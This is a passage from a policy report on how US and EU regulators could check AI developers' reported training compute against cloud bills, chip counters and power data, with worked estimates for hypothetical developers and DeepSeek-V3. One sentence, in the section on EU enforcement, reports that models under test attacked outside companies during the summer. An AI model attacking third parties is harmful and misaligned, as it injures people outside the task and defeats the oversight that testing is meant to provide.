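A licence application would presumably tell BIS who the customer is and how much capacity it wants. It wouldn't show how many hours the customer later used or which model they went into, and the licence requirement isn't aimed at American developers using American clouds. BIS may learn a little about American developers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia,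 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. Those reports could show where an American company is building a cluster, but not what it trains there.

Unlike the voluntary measures, this one carries serious penalties. According to a briefing on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, civil fines for export-control violations are about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. Criminal cases can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

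BIS's authority to impose the rule is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. A company facing a large fine would have good reason to quote that advice in court.

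### What Congress may add

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the argument by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology as well as exports of it, license that access and punish violations. The bill doesn't itself require reports on training compute. Wise (2026) reported in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that the House approved it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It was still a proposal in November, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it by then.

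Similar language may become law sooner through the annual defence authorisation bill. The version the House passed in July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only those involving Defense Department systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach several chip bills to the final version. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

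The package is also expected to include the Chip Security Act, which would have Commerce require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad or monitor inventories of them. Nvidia has already announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can track the location of its processors for government audits. With this information, a regulator would know, for example, that 10,000 accelerators were still in a building in Malaysia, but would need the operator's records to find out who had used them and for how long.

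Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies. They may pursue the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, and override only less strict state laws. States could therefore keep stricter rules, including a duty on cloud providers if one of them revived California's idea.

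## How can the European Commission check a notification?

A developer must tell the European Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand evidence and impose fines. None of the American laws does all of this. But the AI Act doesn't require cloud providers to report a customer's training run, so any record the Commission checks the notification against has to come from the developer itself or from someone who volunteers it.

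The European Commission's *Article 52*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101* pages give the current text of the main provisions, including the July 2026 amendments.

### What a developer must tell the Commission

The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Act classifies models with such capabilities as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

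The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, many will have to notify before training ends. Article 52 requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

A notification therefore needs little checking, because notifying brings the developer more work and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate. The Commission's main difficulty is with a developer that doesn't notify because it calculates its own training compute as below 10^25 operations.

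The imagined developer with the 8 × 10^25 model would have to notify in Europe whether or not it had left out a fifth of its compute. Cloud records matter more for smaller models. Suppose a second developer says its model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, when the true figure is about 3 × 10^25. By leaving out almost three-quarters of the total, far more than the margin of error the Commission's guidelines allow, it has avoided the duties for systemic-risk models.

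A developer that does notify can contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The developer accepts that it crossed the threshold and disputes only the risk, so the Commission learns nothing new about the compute figure from this procedure.

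The second developer should still have a compute figure on file. Article 53 requires technical documentation for general-purpose models above and below the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission can request it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists the contents, including the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of operations), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

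The Commission can compare these numbers. If the second developer says that 8 × 10^24 operations took 27 days, its chips must together have averaged about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the cluster's top speed must be at least that high. The energy figure may be less useful, because Annex XI of the Act lets a developer that doesn't know its energy use base the figure on its computational resources. A developer that did this and understated its compute would also understate its energy use.

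Some developers may not have this documentation. The news site Arab48 explains in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that certain open-source models are exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that releases its model openly and counts 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore conclude that it doesn't need to prepare the documentation. But whether it is exempt would depend partly on the compute figure that the Commission wants to check.

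### Designation without a notification

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, even if the developer never notified it. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users.

Compute is also one of the criteria, and Annex XIII lets the Commission measure it by the number of operations or by a combination of other indicators, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. A cloud bill gives direct evidence of cost and duration, so it could support a designation even if nobody could convert it into an exact number of operations.

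The Commission would probably need stronger evidence to fine the developer for failing to notify than to make a designation. For a fine, it would have to show that the developer had met the condition for notification and had broken the rule intentionally or negligently. Designation mainly affects the developer's future obligations, and the developer can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest if it gives new reasons.

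A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act by sending a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers.

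The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, if at least a third of the panel's members agree and the information is necessary for one of the panel's tasks. It has no equivalent way to obtain a cloud provider's records. It can hold hearings, where a cloud provider could explain how its billing works. But the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a provider is unlikely to discuss one customer's usage there.

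### Whose records the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". The Act uses "provider" for the model's developer, so this power doesn't cover a company that only rented out the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, and the Commission can question them about those, but the phrase "model concerned" probably doesn't let it use the same power to ask Google about the chip hours it sold to Anthropic.

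The Commission has a broader power under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It can demand information about a suspected infringement from the platform and from any other business that may reasonably be aware of such information. An equivalent provision in the AI Act would have covered cloud providers.

The Commission can seek cloud records indirectly by asking the developer for its own copies. Article 91 covers the technical documentation and "any additional information" that the Commission needs to assess compliance. Whether a developer complied with the duty to notify depends on how much compute it used, so this wording could plausibly cover cloud contracts, invoices and usage logs. No court appears to have ruled on this. A developer could object that a complete set of bills also covers experiments and services unrelated to the model. The Commission's request would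 be easier to defend if it covered only the clusters and months in which the model was trained.

An invoice from the developer is still partly independent evidence, because the cloud provider kept the original. The developer would have to forge the invoice to change the hours, which is riskier than choosing a convenient way to count operations.

Leaving an invoice out would be easier. If the second developer rented from two cloud providers but sent bills from only one, nothing in those bills would reveal the other. The Commission could ask for the company's total spending on computing and compare it with the invoices. This might expose a large gap, although the total would also include spending on work unrelated to the model.

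A cloud provider could also volunteer its records, but its customer would probably find out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission conducts cases that may end in a fine. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents accepts that the Commission may give the accused developer access to them. The developer receives the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, while its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions. The cloud provider may also have promised the customer confidentiality, and it would have difficulty justifying the disclosure without a legal order.

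### What evaluations and inspections reach

The Commission can also examine a model directly. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to assess compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The systemic-risk ground covers only models already classified as having such risk. The second developer's model has avoided that classification, so the Commission would first have to request information and find the answer insufficient.

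The procedural rules of July 2026 define access broadly. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, internal access and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

Most of this reveals more about the finished model than about how the developer trained it. The weights show the model's size, one of the main inputs to an estimate of training compute, but not how much data the developer used. The developer may host the model on different machines from the ones it used for training. Employee-level access could be more useful if the developer keeps its training logs on internal systems. But the developer might argue that the Commission may only evaluate the model, not search the developer's files, and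 the rules don't clearly settle this.

These provisions on models don't let officials enter a building and copy the accounts. Officials do have that power over AI systems, the products built on models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75a to the Act. Under that article, when the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can generally inspect the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its books, and seal rooms. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

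An official inspecting a chatbot might come across a cloud invoice for the underlying model. The amended Act restricts the use of information from an inspection to the Act's purposes, and checking a model's classification is arguably one of them. But the officials may examine only books relevant to their task, which here is supervising the chatbot. A developer would have a good argument against an inspection that was really a search for training bills. The bills may also be at the developer's headquarters in California, where Article 75a gives the officials no right of entry.

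### The price of a false answer

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

The same maximum fine applies to a developer that ignores an information request or supplies an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, which makes the indirect route more useful. If the Commission asks for every cloud invoice from a certain period and the developer deliberately omits one, the omission is itself an infringement. The Commission could punish it without first proving that the model crossed 10^25, but would still have to discover that the invoice exists.

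A fine also requires intent or negligence, so a careful developer that made an honest mistake should not be fined. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the period begins when the conduct ends, and a failure to notify arguably continues until the developer notifies. Each information request restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten. The AI Act doesn't require cloud providers to keep usage logs for any of this time, so the Commission may still have the right to bring a case after the most detailed evidence has been deleted.

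### Other European records

The EU already collects some data directly from data centres. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts report to a European database every year. Their reports include the site's owner and operator, its energy and water use, and the amount of data traffic it handled. The public sees only aggregated figures.

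These reports cover whole data centres, so if a site has hundreds of tenants, the Commission can learn almost nothing about any one of them from the annual energy total. The total is more informative if a single developer rents the whole site. Suppose the second developer's cluster drew 15 megawatts for 100 days, using 36 gigawatt-hours. If the site reported only 10 gigawatt-hours for the year, most of the training must have taken place somewhere else. If it reported 50, the run would have been possible there, but the developer could have used the energy for anything. The database also doesn't cover data centres outside the EU, so the Commission can't use it to check a model trained in Texas.

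The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act doesn't look like a substitute for broadening Article 91. When the Commission announced the plan in April 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and make more secure European cloud services available. The announcement did not include a duty to report on individual customers' training. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could add one during negotiations, but broadening Article 91 would probably be simpler.

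### The first months of enforcement

In May 2026, before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission still depended on developers to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

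The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered how developers complied with copyright rules and what data they had trained on. As reported, neither set covered training compute.

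Accounts differ on how many companies received the requests. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave a lower figure in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, saying that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission confirmed a total of more than 30 companies, which fits her count better. Virkkunen also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

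Much of the emphasis on safety is explained by the incidents of the summer, when models under test attacked outside companies. The Commission was still reviewing the answers on 11 October, Arab48 reported. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German news site Heise. These will help it test what a model can do, but such tests can't show how many operations went into training.

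By that point the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation or any dispute over a compute figure, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Without the list, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has notified the Commission. If it were published, a rival, a customer or a member of the scientific panel who knew that a powerful model had used a great deal of compute could see that the model was missing.

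The Commission's enforcement powers do not cover models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### How an unreported model could come to light

Suppose the second developer rents a cluster with a top speed of 10^19 FLOP/s for 100 days and uses it to train one model. Running at 34% of top speed, the cluster performs about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. The developer releases the model in the EU in late 2026 without notifying the Commission. In the model's technical documentation, the developer reports 8 × 10^24 operations and a training time of 27 days.

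An employee who has seen the cloud invoice could report it to the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that the Commission has introduced a confidential whistleblower tool and a separate complaint tool. A company that builds the model into its own products can also complain, but it probably knows only how well the model performs. The scientific panel might notice that the model performs as well as models known to exceed the threshold. That would raise suspicion, though an efficient developer could reach the same performance with less compute.

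The invoice is better evidence because it shows 100 days of rental, while the documentation gives 27 days of training. Running at top speed for 100 days, the cluster could have performed 8.6 × 10^25 operations. That is easily enough to train a model above 10^25, but the invoice doesn't prove that the developer trained one.

The AI Office could now use Article 91 to request the contract, all invoices for the period and the logs of the jobs that produced the final weights. The developer might admit the error and notify late, or it might reply that it spent the other 73 days on failed experiments and a different model. This is plausible, and the job logs should show whether it is true. If the developer invents the explanation, it risks a second fine for a false answer.

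If the developer says it no longer has the logs, the AI Office could treat the answer as insufficient and move to an evaluation. The weights would give the model's size, and the invoice would give the cost and length of the rental. The Commission might designate the model based on this information, its benchmark results and its number of users, but still lack the proof it needs to fine the developer for failing to notify.

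Without the employee's report, the Commission might never have seen the invoice. It could still have requested the technical documentation, but the figures in it, 8 × 10^24 operations and 27 days, are consistent with each other.

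## What can accelerator-hours prove about training compute?

Suppose a regulator obtains the cloud bill for the imagined 8 × 10^25-operation model, and it lists 56 million accelerator-hours on Nvidia H100s. The legal threshold is 10^26 operations, but the bill doesn't include a count of operations. To convert hours into operations, the regulator has to know or assume how fast the chips ran. A fairly small increase in the assumed speed would put this model over the threshold.

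### The developer's count

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model makes a forward pass, in which it predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight to improve the prediction. In the forward pass, each weight (also called a parameter) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

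training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its July guidelines and applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, getting about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house science service, compared the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from the detailed calculation.

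Many recent models use mixture of experts, which divides the model into subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. Using the total parameter count instead can make the result many times too high.

A developer's reported total also depends on how operations are counted. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction, and some software tools for measuring a program's work count the pair as one FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, as chip makers usually do when they state a chip's speed. A developer that copied its total from a tool that counts the pair as one could unintentionally report half the true figure.

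The gap is larger when the model generates its own training data. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and the developer trains it on the best 10. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on one takes six. If the answers are equally long, generating all 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on the best 10 takes 60, for a total of 260. A developer that applied the formula only to the answers it trained on would report 60.

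The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 needed to train on it.

### The provider's count

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = accelerators × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the chip's theoretical top speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 accelerator-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the training run used about 10^23 operations.

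The bill and the chip's specifications give every term in this formula except utilisation. The bill also doesn't list the number of parameters or training tokens, so the cloud provider can't repeat the developer's calculation.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators mainly use the hardware method, partly because developers guard their model designs and dataset sizes more closely than their hardware use. The method also includes work that the parameter formula can miss, such as generating answers. But it can't easily separate work that counts towards the threshold from work that doesn't if both ran on the same chips.

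### Why chips run below their peak

An accelerator reaches its peak rate only if it always has numbers ready to multiply, but it often has to wait for data to arrive from memory or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language-model training at 20% to 60% of the peak rate. Breakdowns have a smaller effect. While Meta was training Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

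Some of the work that chips perform doesn't count as training compute. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all can take more memory than the chips have. Developers therefore often discard activations and recalculate them when needed. If a developer recalculates all of them, the chips in effect make two forward passes per token instead of one, and perform eight operations per parameter instead of six, a third more than training requires.

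Counting recomputation can make a legal difference. A model that needs 9 × 10^24 operations is below the EU threshold of 10^25, but with full recomputation the chips perform 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave recomputation out. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends leaving it out because recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable.

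Engineers use two measures of utilisation. Model FLOPs utilisation counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware FLOPs utilisation also counts recomputation. The two can be very close. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a way to recompute only some of the activations. With this method, a trillion-parameter model reached 56.3% model FLOPs utilisation and 57.0% hardware FLOPs utilisation. A regulator who knows only how many operations the chips performed therefore can't tell whether to subtract about 1% or 25% for recomputation.

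In monitoring software, "utilization" can also mean the share of time a chip is active. The forum post *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* describes a tool that shows this figure. A chip can be active 80% of the time and still perform far less than 80% of its peak operations, so a cloud provider that put that 80% into the formula would overstate the customer's compute.

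### Why the number format changes the peak

Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with typically doubles its peak rate but loses some precision. An H100's peak rate is 989 teraFLOP/s (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Both figures exclude sparsity.

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore perform twice as many countable operations in the same accelerator-hours, for the same bill. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that 16-bit training was the industry standard, as far as anyone had disclosed, and that 8-bit training looked promising.

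A regulator that doesn't know the number format has to assume the fastest one the developer could have used. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest that, for chips that handle several formats at once, regulators apply the peak rate of the shortest format and accept that the result may be too high. Newer Nvidia chips also support 4-bit numbers. If developers can train large models mostly in that format, the peak rate a cautious regulator has to assume will double again.

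### How accurate the developer's figure has to be

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers may use either method, or another one, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, and still be within the margin. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the margin extends past the threshold in the same way.

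The choice of method can change the estimate by more than the margin. Epoch AI compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and Erben and colleagues report that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two when some inputs were guesses.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, uses the Commission's hardware method to estimate that the larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 operations to train. The estimate relies on utilisation measured while training a smaller model. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given less than half that figure. Two honest developers with identical bills could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they measured utilisation or assumed a cautious value. The difference had no legal effect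 in this case because both figures are far below 10^25.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two open sets of guidelines for counting compute: the Forum's brief and draft guidelines on general-purpose models.

Erben and colleagues want regulators to require both estimates from every developer and compare them. They would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of a violation. This test is very loose, since a developer could report a third of its real compute by one method and still pass. The developer also supplies the inputs for both estimates, so it could falsify them consistently and leave no gap. A cloud bill would at least establish the number of chips and the hours.

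### From hours to a ceiling

The provider doesn't know the utilisation, so the safest assumption is 100%. This gives a compute ceiling, the most operations the accelerators could have performed in the recorded hours. One H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour at its 16-bit peak, so reaching 10^26 operations would take 28 million H100-hours. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, it would take 70 million.

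The table adds the B200, a newer Nvidia chip that the Thomson developers used. Their figures imply a peak of about 2,250 teraFLOP/s.

| Accelerator and format | Peak rate (teraFLOP/s) | Hours to reach 10^26 at peak | Hours to reach 10^26 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 28 million | 70 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 14 million | 35 million |
| B200, peak implied by *Thomson* | 2,250 | 12 million | 31 million |

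Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 takes a tenth as many hours in each case. Because the hours depend on the chip and format, a rule written in accelerator-hours would need a separate limit for each combination, and new limits whenever a faster chip came out.

The same arithmetic shows that the estimate by Heim and colleagues of the hardware needed for 10^26 operations is too high. At the 16-bit peak, their 60,000 H100s would perform far more than that in 90 days at 34% utilisation:

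60,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

About 38,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 60,000 could do it in 57 days. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a lower peak rate. Even 60,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of only 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is below the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold for clusters in Executive Order 14110.

### Four possible results

A regulator can compare both the ceiling and the developer's reported compute with the threshold. The examples below assume a threshold of 10^26 operations and H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic.

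| Ceiling from the bill | Developer's report | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^25 (20 million hours) | 3 × 10^25 | The developer is below the threshold, if the bill covers all the chips it used |
| 2 × 10^26 (56 million hours) | 1.1 × 10^26 | The bill and the report are consistent |
| 2 × 10^26 (56 million hours) | 8 × 10^25 | The bill settles nothing |
| 7 × 10^25 (20 million hours) | 8 × 10^25 | The report is too high, or the developer also used other chips |

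The imagined developer is in the third row. Its report of 8 × 10^25 implies that the chips ran at 40% of their peak. If they ran at just over 50%, the model is above 10^26 and the report is false. Both values are within the normal range, so the regulator can't choose between them from the bill. (Whether an unusual implied utilisation should count against a developer is a question for the design of the check.)

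A report above the ceiling, as in the last row, is unlikely to come from a developer trying to avoid a threshold, since that developer would report too little compute. It may mean that the developer also rented chips somewhere else and that the regulator is missing a bill. The regulator should first check the number format, because if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, 20 million hours give a ceiling of 1.4 × 10^26, and the report no longer exceeds it.

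The first row is the only one in which the bill settles whether training crossed the threshold. In *Thomson*, for example, the accelerator-hours for the larger model could have produced 7.1 × 10^23 operations at full speed, about a fourteenth of the EU threshold of 10^25. The training described in the paper therefore could not have crossed the threshold at any level of utilisation. The developers reported those hours themselves, but a cloud provider could confirm them with a bill. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also accepts chip-days multiplied by peak rate as a way to narrow down which models need a closer look.

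However, a ceiling can only clear developers that are well below the threshold. Suppose a developer achieves 40% utilisation and uses every hour on its bill for one model. Its ceiling is two and a half times its true compute, so the ceiling is below 10^26 only if the true figure is below 4 × 10^25. If the true figure is between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26, the developer is under the threshold but can't prove it with its bill. The same is true between 4 × 10^24 and 10^25 under the EU threshold. At 20% utilisation, the true figure would have to be below a fifth of the threshold for the ceiling to clear the developer.

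The bill would clear the imagined developer only if it showed that training took fewer than 28 million accelerator-hours. To reach 8 × 10^25 operations in 28 million accelerator-hours, the chips would have had to run at 80% of their peak, well above the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical.

Everything in the first row also depends on complete and accurate records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a medium effectiveness rating to audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to their customers, a method it describes as new in export enforcement.

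For developers that use far more computing than any one of their models needs, the billed total is nearly always above the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an alternative in which a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, have an inspector verify the entries, and then show that the unexplained hours are too few for a prohibited training run. For H100s running at 16-bit precision and a limit of 10^26 operations, the unexplained hours would have to total less than 28 million. The difficulty is verifying the explained hours, which requires distinguishing different kinds of work on the same chips.

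Proving that a developer underreported its training compute would require a lower bound on the compute it used. Accelerator-hours give only an upper bound, because a customer pays for reserved chips whether they run at 60% of their peak or sit idle.

### A test on DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 to try both counts on a real case. According to its technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and the main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens. The developer's count is therefore:

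6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold. Someone who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak rates for these formats. It reported about 2.66 million accelerator-hours for the main run, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Had DeepSeek rented the chips, a regulator with the bill could have calculated these ceilings:

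- 9.5 × 10^24 at the 16-bit peak, just below the EU threshold
- 1.9 × 10^25 at the 8-bit peak, almost twice the threshold.

DeepSeek performed most of the heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers, so the higher ceiling applies. That ceiling is above the threshold, so it can't be used to clear V3, even though the model's true figure is only a third of the threshold. A regulator that assumed 16-bit training would have correctly concluded that V3 was below the threshold, but only because it used the wrong peak. If another developer had used the same chips and hours with 8-bit numbers at 55% utilisation, its model would have exceeded 10^25, and the same assumption would have led the regulator to clear it by mistake.

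The hours are DeepSeek's own figures, so this tests only the arithmetic, not the company's honesty. They also leave out earlier research and experiments, which a real cloud bill would probably include, raising the ceiling further. V3 is an old model, but developers rarely publish a large model's parameters, tokens and hours together.

### Measuring what the chips did

Heim and colleagues call the total computing available to a customer its compute budget and describe two ways to estimate it. The theoretical budget is the hardware and hours on the bill multiplied by an assumed utilisation, while the empirical budget comes from measurements of what the chips did.

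They describe the theoretical budget as an upper limit, but it is only a strict limit if the assumed utilisation is 100%. With their own figure of 34%, the imagined developer's 56 million hours would give a budget of 6.8 × 10^25 operations, which is less than the 8 × 10^25 that the developer admits to. An average utilisation is useful for a best guess, but a customer that runs its chips more efficiently than average will exceed a limit based on it.

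A cloud provider can replace the assumption with measurements. Accelerators have performance counters that record, for example, how many instructions the chip has executed. Reading them may require the chip maker's software and privileged access to the machine. The provider can also estimate the number of operations by measuring how much data moves in and out of a chip's memory or between machines. Heim and colleagues found that some providers already collect such measurements to maintain and improve their service.

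Suppose the counters showed that the imagined developer's chips performed a total of 8 × 10^25 operations. The ceiling would drop from 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^25, and the regulator could clear the developer, which it could not do from the bill alone. But if the developer had recomputed all its activations, the counters would show about 1.07 × 10^26 for the same training run, even if the developer had reported it honestly. The regulator would then have to find out how much of that was recomputation, probably by checking the developer's code or logs.

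Power readings are less precise, but a provider can take them without looking inside the customer's machines. A working chip draws considerably more power than an idle one, so the provider could identify hours in which the chips did nothing. If the chips were idle for 14 million of the 56 million hours, the ceiling would fall to 1.5 × 10^26. Converting power into operations is harder, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done and depends on how much data the chip moves. Heim and colleagues think calibrating the readings for each type of device could improve the estimates.

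Public experiments with such estimates are still very small. The forum post *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes an attempt to estimate a training job's size from signals an outsider could observe, using two Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old. The post on the Jetson Orin Nano describes an estimator tested on a single small device with 32-bit numbers only. Neither experiment shows much about how accurate such estimates would be on tens of thousands of chips, especially if the customer is trying to distort the signals. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could disguise their work from some measurements, but that doing so would slow training.

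Even perfect counters would measure only how much work the chips did, not what the work was for. If the counters recorded 1.5 × 10^26 operations for the imagined developer, recomputation could explain at most a quarter of them, and the remaining 1.1 × 10^26 would still be above the threshold. The developer could no longer attribute the gap to low utilisation, but it could still say that the chips spent part of their time on something other than training this model.

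## Can training be separated from other work on the same chips?

Suppose a customer's cloud bills for one year add up to 200 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 23,000 chips running continuously. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform roughly 2.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. But that threshold applies to a single model, and a customer this large uses its chips for many things. A single training run would have crossed the threshold only if it used more than about 35% of the year's computation. The bills show only total usage, so the regulator can't tell from them whether any run crossed it.

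### How developers divide their compute

35% would be a large share for one run, judging by OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, not counting the cost of serving users. Only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. OpenAI spent the rest on basic research, synthetic training data, and scaling experiments, which are smaller runs that test how a design behaves as it grows.

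Epoch AI got these figures by combining reports about OpenAI's total computing expenses with its own estimates of what each final run would have cost on a rented cloud. OpenAI owned very few chips at the time, so the estimate covers almost everything it ran.

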